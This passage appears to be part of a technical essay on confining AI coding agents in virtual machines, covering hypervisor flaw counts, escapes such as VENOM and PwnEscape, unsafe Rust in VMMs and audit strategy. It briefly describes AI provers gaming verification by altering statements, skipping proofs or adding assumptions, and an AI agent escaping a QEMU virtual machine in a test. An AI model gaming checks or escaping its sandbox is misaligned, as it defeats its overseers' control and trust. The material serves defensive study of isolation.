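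Developers can reduce this risk by proving a simple property on top of the detailed specification. In the example of the shared page, the proof that A can't change B's memory would fail and expose the mistake. Reviewers could then concentrate on the short statement of isolation and the machine model. DeepMind also tested its specifications by putting two fixed bugs back into Signal's code. ETV Bharat reports that AlphaProof Code proved both altered versions insecure. That is reassuring, but the test covers only known flaws.

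Proofs written by AI agents need some extra checks. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) is right that AI can't undermine a proof's logical soundness, because Lean checks every step, but an agent could still prove something other than what its users wanted. *RAIN* (2026) lists three ways this can happen in Rocq: the agent could change the statement it had to prove, use a command that skips the proof, or add a convenient assumption elsewhere in the project. *RAIN* therefore compares the statement before and after the agent's work and rejects shortcuts. These checks are simple enough to automate, so they seem a minor obstacle compared with writing a good specification.

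The machine model can also be wrong. Saidi acknowledges that AWS's proofs assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, so the proofs don't rule out a faulty chip. A model of memory and registers also usually leaves out timing leaks. Supporters of verification can fairly reply that an unverified hypervisor depends on the same hardware, so a proof doesn't add this weakness. The seL4 and Signal projects also show that developers can avoid assuming that the compiler is correct.

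The practical difficulty in confining an agent is the unverified code around a verified core. The core can stop the agent from touching another guest's memory, but a VMM and the host's network code still handle every packet the agent sends. Under the invented densities from the first section, a flawless KVM would raise the chance that a Firecracker guest finds no reachable flaw only from 19% to 35%, because the VMM and the rest of the host kernel would be unchanged.

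A different design can limit the damage from those flaws. AWS moves storage and networking to dedicated hardware, and the rest of its hypervisor can reach customers' data only through the Isolation Engine. If the design works as Saidi describes, a guest that took over an unverified part of the hypervisor still could not read another customer's memory. But the engine separates whole virtual machines, so a developer who runs ten agents in containers on one Graviton5 server gets no proof that those agents are isolated from each other.

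## Do escapes depend on total code or on the code a guest can reach?

The calculation that gave Firecracker a 61% chance of having no reachable flaw, and QEMU a 6% chance, left out the host kernel both run on. Huici's 40 million lines for a container include every driver in Linux. If escapes depend on total code, each of those drivers adds to the risk. If they depend on the code a guest can reach, a large kernel could be acceptable behind a narrow interface, and a VMM's small size could be weak evidence that the machine it runs on is safe. Past flaws give some evidence about which view is closer to the truth.

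### Where researchers have found flaws

Perez-Botero, Szefer and Lee (2013), in *Characterizing Hypervisor Vulnerabilities in Cloud Computing Servers*, searched four public databases for flaws in the hypervisors KVM and Xen. Xen runs directly on the hardware and leaves management to a privileged Linux virtual machine. By July 15, 2012, the databases listed 59 flaws in Xen and 38 in KVM. Both hypervisors used QEMU for their emulated devices, so the counts include flaws in QEMU.

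The researchers assigned each flaw to one of 11 functions. They also recorded the least privileged position from which an attacker could trigger it and the most privileged part of the system it could compromise. The 11 functions fall into five groups:

| Function | Flaws in Xen | Flaws in KVM |
|---|---|---|
| Device emulation, including virtio-style devices | 20 (33.9%) | 15 (39.5%) |
| Virtual processors, memory, interrupts and timers | 12 (20.3%) | 17 (44.7%) |
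| Handling a guest's switches and requests to the hypervisor | 6 (10.2%) | 3 (7.9%) |
| Management tools, local and remote | 16 (27.1%) | 3 (7.9%) |
| Optional add-ons | 5 (8.5%) | 0 |

Device emulation accounted for more than a third of the flaws in each hypervisor. Perez-Botero and colleagues attribute this to the number of devices QEMU can emulate, which include several models of network card that do the same job. They recommend that developers maintain a small set of secure devices instead. Insinuator's *Analysis of Hypervisor Breakouts* (2013) lists well-known flaws that allowed escapes, including one in VMware's 3D graphics driver, one in KVM's emulated hardware, and a path traversal flaw in VMware's tools. The path traversal flaw is a logic error that Rust would not have prevented.

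The KVM figures are evidence against judging a boundary by its total lines of code. QEMU handles most of the device emulation, and KVM itself handles most of the work in the second and third rows of the table. By the 2020 counts, QEMU has 92% of the two programs' combined code, but it had only 15 of these 35 flaws. KVM had the other 20 in a twelfth as much code, or roughly 15 times as many per line.

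This comparison is rough because the line counts are eight years newer than the flaws, KVM also emulates a few devices, and researchers may have searched KVM harder for flaws. But much of the difference probably comes from how much of each codebase a guest can reach. QEMU includes code that emulates other types of processor, which a guest running on KVM doesn't use, while nearly every guest depends on KVM's handling of processors and memory.

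Some flaws are in code that a guest can't attack. An attacker could trigger 67 of the 97 flaws from inside a guest, 17 only from the host, and the other 13 over the network, mostly through Xen's web-based management tools. Whether a guest could reach those 13 depended on the operator's network, so two companies running the same version of Xen could have had different amounts of reachable code.

Later counts are less useful here because they sort flaws in other ways. Chandramouli, Singhal and colleagues (2019) studied more recent Xen and KVM flaws for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and TheServerSide's *Forensic analysis helps close gaps in hypervisor vulnerabilities* reports the results by effect. Denial of service made up 44% of the attacks that Xen's flaws allowed and 63% of those that KVM's allowed. Privilege escalation, the effect closest to an escape, made up 30%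 for Xen and 11% for KVM. These figures suggest that many reachable flaws can only crash something, but they don't show whether device emulation still causes a third of the total.

All such counts depend on what developers choose to report. Xen Project's *Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Platform Security* warns that many open-source projects don't handle low-severity flaws as security issues, and that some technologies have no single complete list. Xen's 59 flaws and KVM's 38 therefore don't show which hypervisor was safer.

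### A floppy drive that nobody had asked for

Listing the devices attached to a virtual machine can give a wrong estimate of how much code a guest can reach. VENOM, a QEMU flaw that became public in May 2015, is an example. It was a memory error in the C code that imitates a floppy disk controller. SC Magazine's *‘VENOM’ vulnerability enables virtual machine escapes* reports that Jason Geffner, a security researcher at CrowdStrike, found the flaw when it was about ten years old.

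Red Hat's *VENOM* describes a flaw in QEMU's virtual floppy disk controller. QEMU created this controller for every x86 guest, whatever its configuration, and operators could not remove or disable it, even though hardly any cloud servers needed a floppy drive in 2015. An administrator of the guest could potentially use the flaw to run code on the host with the privileges of the QEMU process, which Red Hat says meant full administrator rights in the worst case.

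CrowdStrike gave a slightly different reason for the exposure. In a notice quoted in *Venom exploit?* (Redling, 2015), it blamed an unrelated bug that kept the floppy code active even after an administrator had explicitly disabled the drive. On either account, machines configured without a floppy drive were still vulnerable.

VENOM would have been just as reachable in a much smaller program with the same controller, so QEMU's size alone didn't make the flaw dangerous. VMware and Microsoft's Hyper-V are also large products, but eWEEK's *VENOM Driver Flaw Puts Cloud Services, Virtualized Servers at Risk* reports that neither was affected.

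However, VENOM does support Firecracker's method of making a VMM small by deleting devices from the source code. No configuration mistake can expose deleted code, but a QEMU operator who disables a device has to trust that the setting works. Total code therefore matters partly because people are often wrong about which parts of it a guest can reach.

### PwnEscape, a flaw beneath both VMMs

PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), the flaw for which Vercel paid Paulos Yibelo $50,000 in 2026, is a harder test for small VMMs. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announced it as "a KVM zero day", meaning a flaw in KVM that had no fix yet, and Cybernews reported it that way in early October. Once the details were public, Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* identified the vulnerable component as the Linux kernel's networking code rather than KVM.

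PwnEscape is a memory error in the C code that handles IPv4 packets on the host. When the agent in the first section installed a package, Firecracker passed its request to the host kernel for delivery. The flaw is in that delivery code, outside both Firecracker and KVM. A QEMU guest's packets can take the same route, so neither replacing QEMU with a VMM one twenty-eighth its size nor rewriting the VMM in Rust would have removed the flaw.

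Gerke reports in *PwnEscape hebelt die Isolation von VMs aus* that the kernel's developers traced the error to Linux 2.6.27, released in 2008. Agache and colleagues had expected the kernel paths that Firecracker uses to have relatively few flaws because so much other software uses them too. One old flaw doesn't refute that, but at least one serious error remained in those paths for 18 years despite heavy use. Gerke also reports that the developer responsible, Michael Tsirkin, describes the fix as an additional safeguard, with a broader check still to come.

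Accounts of the attack can easily confuse two demonstrations. On Vercel's production system, the researchers showed that a guest could read some of the host's memory. They took full control of a host only on their own laboratory machines, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*, which also reports that their tests crashed a server along with its virtual machines. iTnews reports that for the full escape, Yibelo ran Firecracker 1.16.1 as the host's administrator and without the jailer, which is not how operators are meant to run it in production.

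The demonstration ran without the jailer, which makes it less representative of a well-run service. With the jailer in place, an attacker who took control of Firecracker would have had few privileges and a short list of permitted system calls. But the host kernel enforces those limits, and PwnEscape is a flaw in the host kernel. An attacker who could change enough of the kernel's memory might be able to remove the limits. The published demonstrations don't show how much protection the jailer would have given.

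Amazon Web Services said in an October 15 bulletin that PwnEscape did not affect EC2, Lambda or Fargate, and that customers of those services did not need to act. Lambda and Vercel both run Firecracker on Amazon's hardware, but Vercel rents whole physical servers and so is responsible for the host software. According to iTnews, companies that run their own KVM hosts with this kind of networking had to install a new kernel and restart.

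Amazon's assurance is a vendor's statement about its own products. Firecracker doesn't deserve the credit for it, since the flaw affected other people's Firecracker hosts. More likely, Amazon's hosts handle guests' packets differently. For example, AWS has moved EC2's networking to dedicated hardware, though that may not be the reason.

The Linux kernel team scored PwnEscape's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE gave it 8.8 because they assumed that an attacker needs some privileges inside the guest. That requirement matters little for a coding agent, which often has administrator rights in its own virtual machine.

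Supporters of small boundaries can fairly cite PwnEscape as evidence, because the flaw was in the largest part of the TCB and NOVA's developers would have kept network code out of the privileged core. But PwnEscape is also a reason not to quote Firecracker's 50,000 lines as if they were the whole boundary.

### Adding the shared kernel to the calculation

The earlier comparison of the two VMMs can include the host kernel with one more term. Suppose both VMMs depend on the same 250,000 lines of kernel code, that this code has 0.01 undiscovered flaws per thousand lines, and that a guest can reach half of it:

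$$\lambda_{\text{shared}} = 250 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 1.25$$

Adding this to each VMM's expected flaws gives

$$\lambda_{\text{QEMU}} = 2.8 + 1.25 = 4.05, \qquad e^{-4.05} \approx 1.7\%$$

$$\lambda_{\text{Firecracker}} = 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75, \qquad e^{-1.75} \approx 17\%$$

With the new term, the chance that Firecracker has no flaw a guest can reach falls from 61% to 17%, and QEMU's falls from 6% to under 2%. The term multiplies both chances by about 0.29, so Firecracker is still ten times as likely as QEMU to have no reachable flaw. But an operator probably cares more about whether the boundary will hold than about how it compares with QEMU, and Firecracker's chance of having at least one reachable flaw is now 83%, up from 39%.

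The shared kernel also changes where further work would help most. It contributes 71% of Firecracker's expected flaws but only 31% of QEMU's. Without the kernel, halving Firecracker's code would raise its chance of having no flaws from 61% to 78%. With the kernel included, the same work would raise that chance only from 17% to 22%, and a perfect VMM would raise it only to 29%. Halving the kernel code that the guest can reach would raise it to 32%.

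These values are illustrative, and the results depend strongly on the kernel's flaw density:

| Assumed flaws per thousand lines of shared kernel | Expected flaws in shared kernel | QEMU: chance of none | Firecracker: chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel left out | 0 | 6% | 61% |
| 0.001 | 0.125 | 5% | 54% |
| 0.01 | 1.25 | 1.7% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

If the kernel code on a guest's path has a tenth as many flaws per line as the VMMs, as Agache and colleagues' argument might suggest, the size of the VMM still largely determines the chance of a flawless boundary. If it has ten times as many, the choice of VMM hardly affects that chance. Because both boundaries depend on the same kernel code, they can also fail together. A company that ran half its guests under QEMU and half under Firecracker could have had PwnEscape on every host.

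Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reports a test from August 2026 in which an AI agent escaped from an ordinary QEMU/KVM virtual machine but not from Firecracker, although Firecracker's host crashed. The result is consistent with the calculation but can't confirm its numbers, because it comes from a single test on one computer with an older Linux release.

### Measuring reachable code

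Researchers can measure reachable code in two main ways, and the results can differ widely. One is to run a guest and record which lines of host code execute, as Anjali and colleagues did. This gives only a minimum. Fuzzing from inside the guest can raise it by trying many unusual requests.

The other method is static analysis, which starts from every point where a guest's data enters the host and follows every function call that could come next. This should give a maximum for the amount of code a guest can reach. In C, though, which function gets called often depends on values set while the program is running, so the analysis has to include every possible function, and many of those calls never happen on a particular machine.

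Anjali and colleagues' benchmarks under Firecracker ran 77,392 of the 806,318 lines in the host kernel as built. At 0.01 flaws per thousand lines, the gap could be as wide as 0.8 expected flaws in the lines that ran and 8.1 in the whole kernel. The calculation above assumed 125,000 reachable lines, which is between the two line counts but much closer to the lower one.

A quicker method is to count the interfaces that the guest or a compromised VMM can use, such as the 24 system calls that Firecracker's jailer permits or the 270 that QEMU can require. The count is useful for checking a configuration, but it is a poor measure of how much code they can reach, because one permitted call might read a clock while another sends a packet through most of the host's networking code.

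Operators can also check whether a guest on their own machines could have reached each past flaw. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* quotes the security company Depthfirst's count of 5,976 Linux kernel flaws published since the start of 2026. That number is alarming for anyone running containers, because they share the host's kernel, although many of the flaws will be in drivers and features that a given host doesn't use. A virtual machine is exposed to fewer of them.

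One of the 2026 flaws, Copy Fail, was in the kernel's cryptography interface and let an ordinary user become administrator on most Linux systems released since 2017. Srnka says in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why* that the flaw did not affect the agent sandboxes his company sells. This is a vendor's claim, but it fits the design of a virtual machine, where the guest's own kernel handles calls to that interface. The same reasoning does not rule out PwnEscape for a Firecracker guest with ordinary networking, because the guest's packets do reach the host kernel.

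An operator has to repeat these checks after upgrades. Cybernews describes a Linux networking feature that for years ran only on IBM mainframes, where few people examined it. Developers then reorganized the code, and the feature began to run on ordinary PCs and servers. It contained a serious memory error that some users could exploit to become administrators. In the formula's terms, *r* increased on those machines even though nobody had introduced a new flaw. This is another reason to delete code that a host doesn't need, even if no guest can reach it today.

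### Taking code out of reach

Removing devices is the simplest way to reduce reachable code. An agent that compiles programs needs a disk and perhaps a network card, but no sound card or display. Given VENOM, it is safer to build a VMM without the unwanted devices than to switch them off. It is also safer to check the running program afterwards.

Turning off unneeded hypervisor features also reduces the code a guest can reach. Nested virtualization, for example, lets a guest run its own virtual machines, which most coding agents don't need to do. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* describes a use-after-free flaw in KVM's support for nested virtualization on AMD processors. The flaw, which Linux's developers fixed in November 2026, let a guest's administrator read and change the host's memory. Researchers read about 127 GB from a host at the cloud company DigitalOcean.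 A guest can't reach the flaw if nested virtualization is off on the host.

Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* therefore advised operators to switch the feature off and restart their hosts until patched kernels arrived. Switching it off would also have protected most machines from Januscape, the KVM flaw from 2010 that won Google's top reward, because standard deployments then skip the vulnerable code, according to SC Media. A smaller VMM would not have helped, since Root.cz's *Januscape* notes that the attack needed no cooperation from QEMU or any other VMM. Switching the feature off does hinder agents that test virtual machine software or run phone emulators.

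For a virtual machine, system-call filters help only after a guest has taken over the VMM. Red Hat thought they might help in this way with VENOM. They can't stop a guest from reaching a flaw like PwnEscape, because the VMM must be able to send packets for the network to work.

To reduce that exposure, operators can move networking out of the host kernel. gVisor normally does this by processing packets in its own network code, which also lets it use fewer host system calls. A virtual machine's packets can go to a separate program with few privileges, or to dedicated hardware as on AWS. If networking accounts for half of the shared kernel's expected flaws in the earlier calculation, moving it would raise Firecracker's chance from 17% to 32%.

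That result assumes the replacement adds no flaws of its own, which is unlikely for code that has had less scrutiny than Linux's. The benefit comes mainly from giving the replacement fewer privileges. Moving packets through a separate program can also slow the network.

A firewall in the host kernel adds code that a guest can reach, because it has to examine the guest's packets. Operators usually have to accept this, because an agent with unrestricted network access can do harm without exploiting any flaw. Vercel argues that isolation requires both the microVM and the host's network controls to hold, because an agent with an overlooked network path doesn't need to break out of its virtual machine.

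A filter can also keep dangerous input away from flawed code. Clubic reports that after PwnEscape became public, the hosting company Hetzner installed a temporary filter on its hosts, while its competitor Netcup began restarting servers to install the corrected kernel. A filter is faster to install than a new kernel, but it blocks only the inputs its authors anticipated. If an agent can work from files the operator has already downloaded, its virtual machine can run without a network card and so send no packets through the host's network code.

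## What still fails in boundaries written in memory-safe languages

VENOM, Januscape and PwnEscape were all flaws in C code. Going by the figures from Android and Firefox, a VMM in Rust or a user-space kernel in Go should have far fewer memory errors of its own. Some memory errors can remain because parts of a VMM have to be unsafe code, and logic errors can remain because neither language prevents them.

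### Why a VMM needs unsafe code

Code inside a Rust `unsafe` block can do things the compiler cannot check, such as reading memory at an arbitrary address. Many programs never need `unsafe` outside their libraries, but a VMM needs it as soon as it creates a guest.

To give the guest its memory, the VMM requests a region of, say, 512 MB from the host kernel. The kernel returns the region's starting address. The compiler can't tell from the address how long the region is or when the VMM will release it, so any code that uses the address to read or write memory has to be unsafe.

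The guest then keeps running while the VMM reads the region. Rust's compiler normally assumes that an ordinary value won't change while other code holds a reference for reading it, and it optimizes on that assumption, which is false for guest memory. If the VMM reads a message's length from the region, checks that it is at most 64, and reads it again when making the copy, the guest could change the length to 100 between the two reads. Even if the source code reads the length only once, an optimizing compiler could produce two reads.

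Kernel interfaces also take pointers. The VMM tells KVM the address and size of the guest's memory, and KVM keeps using them after the call returns. If the VMM released the region too early and put other data at that address, the guest might be able to read that data. The compiler can't catch this mistake because it checks only the VMM's code, not what the kernel does with an address. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) consider unsafe operations unavoidable in a VMM, since code that deals with hardware must eventually use raw pointers.

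### Keeping the unsafe code in one place

Developers can still keep most of this code away from the devices. A project called rust-vmm maintains Rust components for several VMMs, and its vm-memory library, which Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor use, handles access to guest memory. With it, a device could receive the message like this:

```rust
let len: u32 = mem.read_obj(len_addr)?;
let len = len as usize;
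if len > buf.len() {
    return Err(Error::TooLong);
}
mem.read_slice(&mut buf[..len], data_addr)?;
```

The first line copies the length out of guest memory. Inside `read_obj`, the library finds the region that contains the guest's address, checks that the whole value lies within it, and computes the matching host address. It then copies the bytes with an operation that the compiler may not repeat. If the address is outside the guest's memory, the `?` makes the function return an error. The device then checks its own copy of the length, which the guest cannot change, and the last line fetches the message with the same precautions.

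None of this is unsafe code. If the programmer forgot the length check, Rust's bounds check would stop the program at the last line. The library would also let a programmer read the length twice by mistake. Each read would be memory-safe, but the device might act on a length it had never checked, which is a logic error.

The arrangement works only under conditions that the compiler can't verify. The vm-memory library's record of the guest's memory must match the regions that the host kernel provided, and devices must use the library's checked functions. A VMM can also get a raw address from vm-memory, for example to pass a buffer to a system call, and the library can't check what the VMM does with that address.

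Rust code can't safely treat bytes written by a guest as every type of value. A Boolean must be 0 or 1 in memory, for example, and the program's behavior is undefined if it reads a Boolean where the guest has written a 7. Programmers therefore have to declare, in code marked unsafe, which types can safely hold arbitrary bytes. A wrong declaration could bring memory errors back into code that looks safe.

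Finally, unsafe code must not rely on safe code to be correct. In 2023 rust-vmm's developers fixed a flaw in the vm-memory library, CVE-2023-41051, that broke this rule. Some of the library's functions relied on a method to return as much memory as they requested. The library's own implementations of that method did so, but another developer could write one entirely in safe Rust that returned less, and the library could then access memory out of bounds.

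### The flaw that Mythos Preview found

In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found a memory error in a production VMM written in a memory-safe language. The error, an out-of-bounds write in unsafe code, let a hostile guest write to the memory of the VMM's process on the host.

A guest could easily have used the flaw to crash the VMM. Mythos Preview failed to produce a working exploit, though Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw could conceivably form part of one. Its failure is weak evidence that nobody else could write one, especially as models have improved at this kind of work since then.

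Anthropic withheld the project's name because the developers had not yet released a fix. It published a hash of the document describing the flaw and promised to release the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the developers. As of July 17, Anthropic still hadn't named the project in the post.

Firecracker is the most likely candidate. On the day of the post, Amazon published a bulletin about CVE-2026-5747, an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker's optional PCI code, and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. Anthropic (2026) includes this flaw in a public list of its models' findings and gives its severity as high. But as of November 2, the list doesn't link the flaw to the April post. Readers can't match the fingerprints either, because the post and the list use different versions of the hash function. The post also described its flaw as unpatched, while Amazon's bulletin named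 two fixed versions. Anthropic may have written the post before those versions came out.

The consequences are similar. According to Amazon's bulletin, the guest's administrator could use the Firecracker flaw to crash the VMM and, under additional conditions, potentially run code on the host. The bulletin doesn't mention unsafe code, but safe Rust can't write out of bounds, so unsafe code must have been involved unless the compiler was faulty.

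NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, also lists division by zero as a weakness under the same number. Rust checks for that and stops the program, so this part of the flaw could crash a microVM but not corrupt memory.

### Published flaws in Rust and Go boundaries

Public records for 2026 include at least three flaws in the Rust VMMs Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, and three more in Kata Containers, which starts such VMMs and connects containers to them:

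| Advisory | Software | Kind of flaw | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5747 | Firecracker | Memory error | A guest crashes the VMM and may run code on the host |
| CVE-2026-45782 | Cloud Hypervisor | Memory error | A guest corrupts the VMM's memory |
| CVE-2026-27211 | Cloud Hypervisor | Logic error | A guest reads files on the host |
| CVE-2026-47243 | Kata Containers | Logic error in surrounding tools | The guest's administrator becomes the host's administrator |
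| CVE-2026-44210 | Kata Containers | Logic error in surrounding tools | Escape from the virtual machine |
| CVE-2026-24834 | Kata Containers with Cloud Hypervisor | Logic error in surrounding tools | A container takes over its own guest |

Two of the six are memory errors and four are logic errors. Three of the logic errors are in the tools around the VMM or in how those tools work with it.

Cloud Hypervisor had one memory error and one logic error, both in its virtual disk. vuln.today, a site that collects advisories, describes the memory error as a use after free with a severity of 8.9 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-27211* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, gives the logic error 9.1 on the same version of the scale. The logic error let the guest read any host file that the VMM's process had permission to read. NVD's *CVE-2026-27211* (2026) classifies it as external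 control of a file name or path. It resembles the example from the first section, in which a program opens the wrong file without an invalid memory access.

Docker's *CVE-2026-24834* describes a less serious flaw, which let a program in a Kata container change the file system of the surrounding virtual machine and gain administrator rights there. The developers believe that the host and other guests were not at risk. The flaw still removed a layer of protection, because several escapes work only for an attacker who already has administrator rights in the guest, and a container is supposed to withhold them.

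None of the six involves resource exhaustion, but Firecracker had such a flaw in 2020. Its serial port buffer could grow without limit and take more of the host's memory than the operator intended (CVE-2020-27174). Rust prevents a program from using memory after releasing it, but doesn't limit how much the program requests. Operators can contain such flaws by limiting each VMM process's memory from outside the process.

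Isolation software written in Go has had similar logic errors. In 2018 gVisor's developers fixed an error in its system-call filter that allowed a confined program to rename files on the host (CVE-2018-16359). Anthropic's list also includes a 2026 flaw in runc, the Go program that starts containers for Docker, which could let a container write to the host's files.

These numbers are too small to rank the products, and a number may be low only because few people have looked. Cloud Hypervisor's use-after-free was present from version 21.0 to 51.1. Anyone who judged the program by its published memory errors during that time would have missed it.

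The absence of crosvm and gVisor from the table is also weak evidence that they lack serious flaws. Anthropic's list doesn't name them or Cloud Hypervisor, but Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects by November 2, and it reveals the project and type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. A project missing from the list may have no serious flaws, but it may also be that nobody has searched it or that its developers are still working on a fix. crosvm's flaws may also be harder to count because it ships as part of ChromeOS and Android.

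### Kata's file-sharing flaw

The Kata flaw with the worst outcome, CVE-2026-47243, was in Rust code. Kata has an older runtime in Go and a newer one in Rust, called runtime-rs. To share files between host and guest, the runtime starts a separate host program, virtiofsd, whose current version is also in Rust. Bombo's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) explains that runtime-rs ran virtiofsd as the host's administrator. OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) describes the result as an escape from guest administrator to host administrator, with a severity of 9.2.

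The file-sharing program carried out a request from the guest that the boundary should not have allowed, and it had enough privilege on the host for the request to do serious harm. No memory error was involved, and the Rust compiler can't detect either mistake because it has no information about which host files a guest should be able to affect.

OpenNET also limits the problem to runtime-rs, so operators who had stayed with the older Go runtime apparently avoided it. This is little evidence about Rust and Go themselves, since both are memory-safe and the error had nothing to do with memory. But it shows that a rewrite can introduce logic errors while removing other flaws, which is the usual argument for keeping code that people have already examined.

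The flaw is also relevant to Edera's decision to rewrite QEMU's file-sharing component in Rust. Edera was right that such code is prone to memory errors in C, but file sharing would still be risky without them, because the host has to correctly interpret all the names, links and permissions the guest sends. Firecracker's designers removed file sharing and gave the guest only numbered disk blocks. Removing file sharing would have prevented this escape, which happened even though the code was written in a memory-safe language.

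GCVE's *CVE-2026-44210* (2026) records another Kata escape involving the same file-sharing program. The flaw was an argument injection, a logic error in which untrusted text changes the options that one program passes to another. A buyer who judges Kata safe because its VMM is small and written in Rust would miss both flaws, since neither was in the VMM.

Bombo announced the first flaw on May 21, when the fixed version, 3.31.0, was already available. The entry in the OSV database is dated August 7, eleven weeks later. An operator who relied on that database alone could have run a vulnerable version for those eleven weeks without a warning.

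### Which lines to examine first

In *Memory-Safety Challenge Considered Solved?* (2021), Xu, Chen and colleagues studied 186 bug reports, including every Rust memory-safety flaw with a CVE number up to the end of 2020. All of the memory errors required unsafe code somewhere, which helps an auditor. The bugs that Microsoft's team found in Rust's standard library in 2026 fit this pattern, since the library contains plenty of unsafe code.

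*Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (Evans, Campbell and Soffa, 2020) found that fewer than 30% of Rust libraries used the `unsafe` keyword themselves, but more than half depended on unsafe code once calls into other libraries were included. An audit that covered only a VMM project's own files could therefore miss much of the unsafe code the VMM runs, including that in vm-memory.

An auditor can find all of these places with a text search. gVisor's developers make the search easier by requiring unsafe Go code to be in files whose names end in "unsafe.go". In C, nearly any line that uses a pointer could contain a memory error, so an auditor has no short list of places to check first.

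A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could help. Suppose a guest can reach 25,000 lines of Firecracker, as in the first section, and 1,000 of those lines are unsafe. In C, let the density be 0.01 flaws per thousand lines, of which 70% are memory errors. The remaining 30% are logic errors, which Rust doesn't affect. Suppose also that unsafe Rust has ten times as many memory errors per line as C, because it does the most delicate work. The expected numbers of flaws are then

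$$\lambda_{\text{logic}} = 25 \times 0.003 = 0.075, \qquad \lambda_{\text{unsafe}} = 1 \times 0.07 = 0.07$$

At 1,000 lines a day, an auditor could read the unsafe code, which contains almost half of the expected flaws, in one day. The other 24,000 lines contain most of the rest and would take 24 more days. If unsafe code were no worse than C, it would contain about 9% of the expected flaws, but still more than three times as many per line as the other code.

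In practice the audit would take more than one day, because code elsewhere can make an unsafe line wrong. Qin, Chen and colleagues examined 70 memory-safety bugs in *Understanding Memory and Thread Safety Practices and Issues in Real-World Rust Programs* (2020). In the largest group, the mistake was in safe code and the invalid access happened later in unsafe code. For example, a safe function might calculate the wrong length and pass it to an unsafe copy. The auditor has to trace each value in an unsafe block to its source and check every place that can change it. A library with a narrow interface, such as vm-memory, reduces that work because it checks addresses and lengths itself.

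No keyword like `unsafe` marks where logic errors might be, and fuzzers easily miss them. Anthropic also found reports of logic errors harder to verify, because it lacked the nearly perfect automatic check it uses for memory errors. A team that searches only the unsafe code of Cloud Hypervisor or Kata would probably miss the flaws with the highest severity scores in the table.

An auditor can still narrow the search by starting with the calls that a VMM and its helper programs use to open host files, start other programs and send packets. These calls are limited in number, and a text search will find most of them too. For each one, the auditor can check whether the guest can influence the file name, the options or the destination. Both the Cloud Hypervisor and the Kata flaws let a guest misuse the host's files, so these calls would have been a reasonable place to look.

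Operators can also reduce the damage from remaining logic errors by giving each program fewer privileges. The guest in the Cloud Hypervisor case could read only the files that the VMM's process could read. If Kata's file-sharing program had been limited to one shared folder instead of running as the host's administrator, the same mistake would probably have exposed little beyond that folder.

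## Does examination use up the flaws?

Engineers who trust KVM because capable people have searched it for flaws since 2007 assume that searching uses them up. Each fix leaves one fewer flaw for an attacker. But if a program has thousands of flaws, or if everyone searches the same parts, many years of audit may barely reduce an attacker's chance of finding one.

### Reports from old OpenBSD code

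In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla studied reports of flaws in four operating systems and could not rule out that people kept finding them at a constant rate for years. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) concluded that the supply of security bugs seemed "practically inexhaustible", and gave a rule of thumb of one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of commercial code. By that rule, Firecracker's 50,000 lines would contain about 17 serious flaws and QEMU's 1.4 million about 470, so fixing a single flaw would hardly improve the security of either program.

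Two years later, Ozment and Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine*, which studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They reasoned that if vulnerability reports weren't declining there, they probably weren't declining in products whose developers cared less about security.

They started with OpenBSD 2.3, released in May 1998, and used OpenBSD's security page and four public databases to collect the flaws reported over the next 7.5 years. They then read earlier versions of the source code by hand to find when each flaw was introduced. This let them separate the flaws already present in version 2.3 from those added later. A single total could have hidden a decline in the old flaws if developers were adding new ones.

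Of the 140 flaws, 87 had been in version 2.3. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the 95% ranges for the two halves (43 to 73 and 18 to 38) don't overlap. Only one of seven statistical models fitted the data acceptably, and it estimated that about 68% of the old flaws had been reported. That implies around 129 old flaws in total, with 42 still undiscovered in late 2005. Those 42 flaws in about 10 million lines amount to 0.004 per thousand lines, which is fairly close to the invented density of 0.01 in the earlier calculations and far below the 0.33 implied by the rule of thumb.

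The decline was slow, since people took at least 2.6 years to report half of the old flaws. Ozment and Schechter also had no record of how many people were searching, or how hard. Reports fall when people lose interest as well as when flaws run out.

Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, counted the people who fixed flaws. For Mozilla and the Tomcat web server, that number rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes might therefore mean only that fewer people were working on them, but it might also be that fewer people were needed because there were fewer flaws.

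In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. Both products became more secure with age, but today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from removing old flaws, as supporters of long examination would expect.

### How long flaws survive

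Another approach is to measure how old flaws are when developers fix them, which depends less on the amount of searching than a count of reports does. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimates this age for more than 5,400 flaws in 11 open-source projects. The average was 4.1 years overall, 4.7 for Linux and 4.8 for QEMU.

The average age of the flaws that developers fixed also rose by about 43 days each year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought developers were probably adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them. In 2010, a prominent kernel developer had given the journalist Jonathan Corbet a more optimistic explanation for the trend, that developers were fixing flaws faster than they added them, so the ones left to find were mostly old. If that were right, young flaws should make up a shrinking share of the fixes. Instead, the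 distribution of ages kept the same shape, with many young flaws and progressively fewer old ones, and stretched as the code aged.

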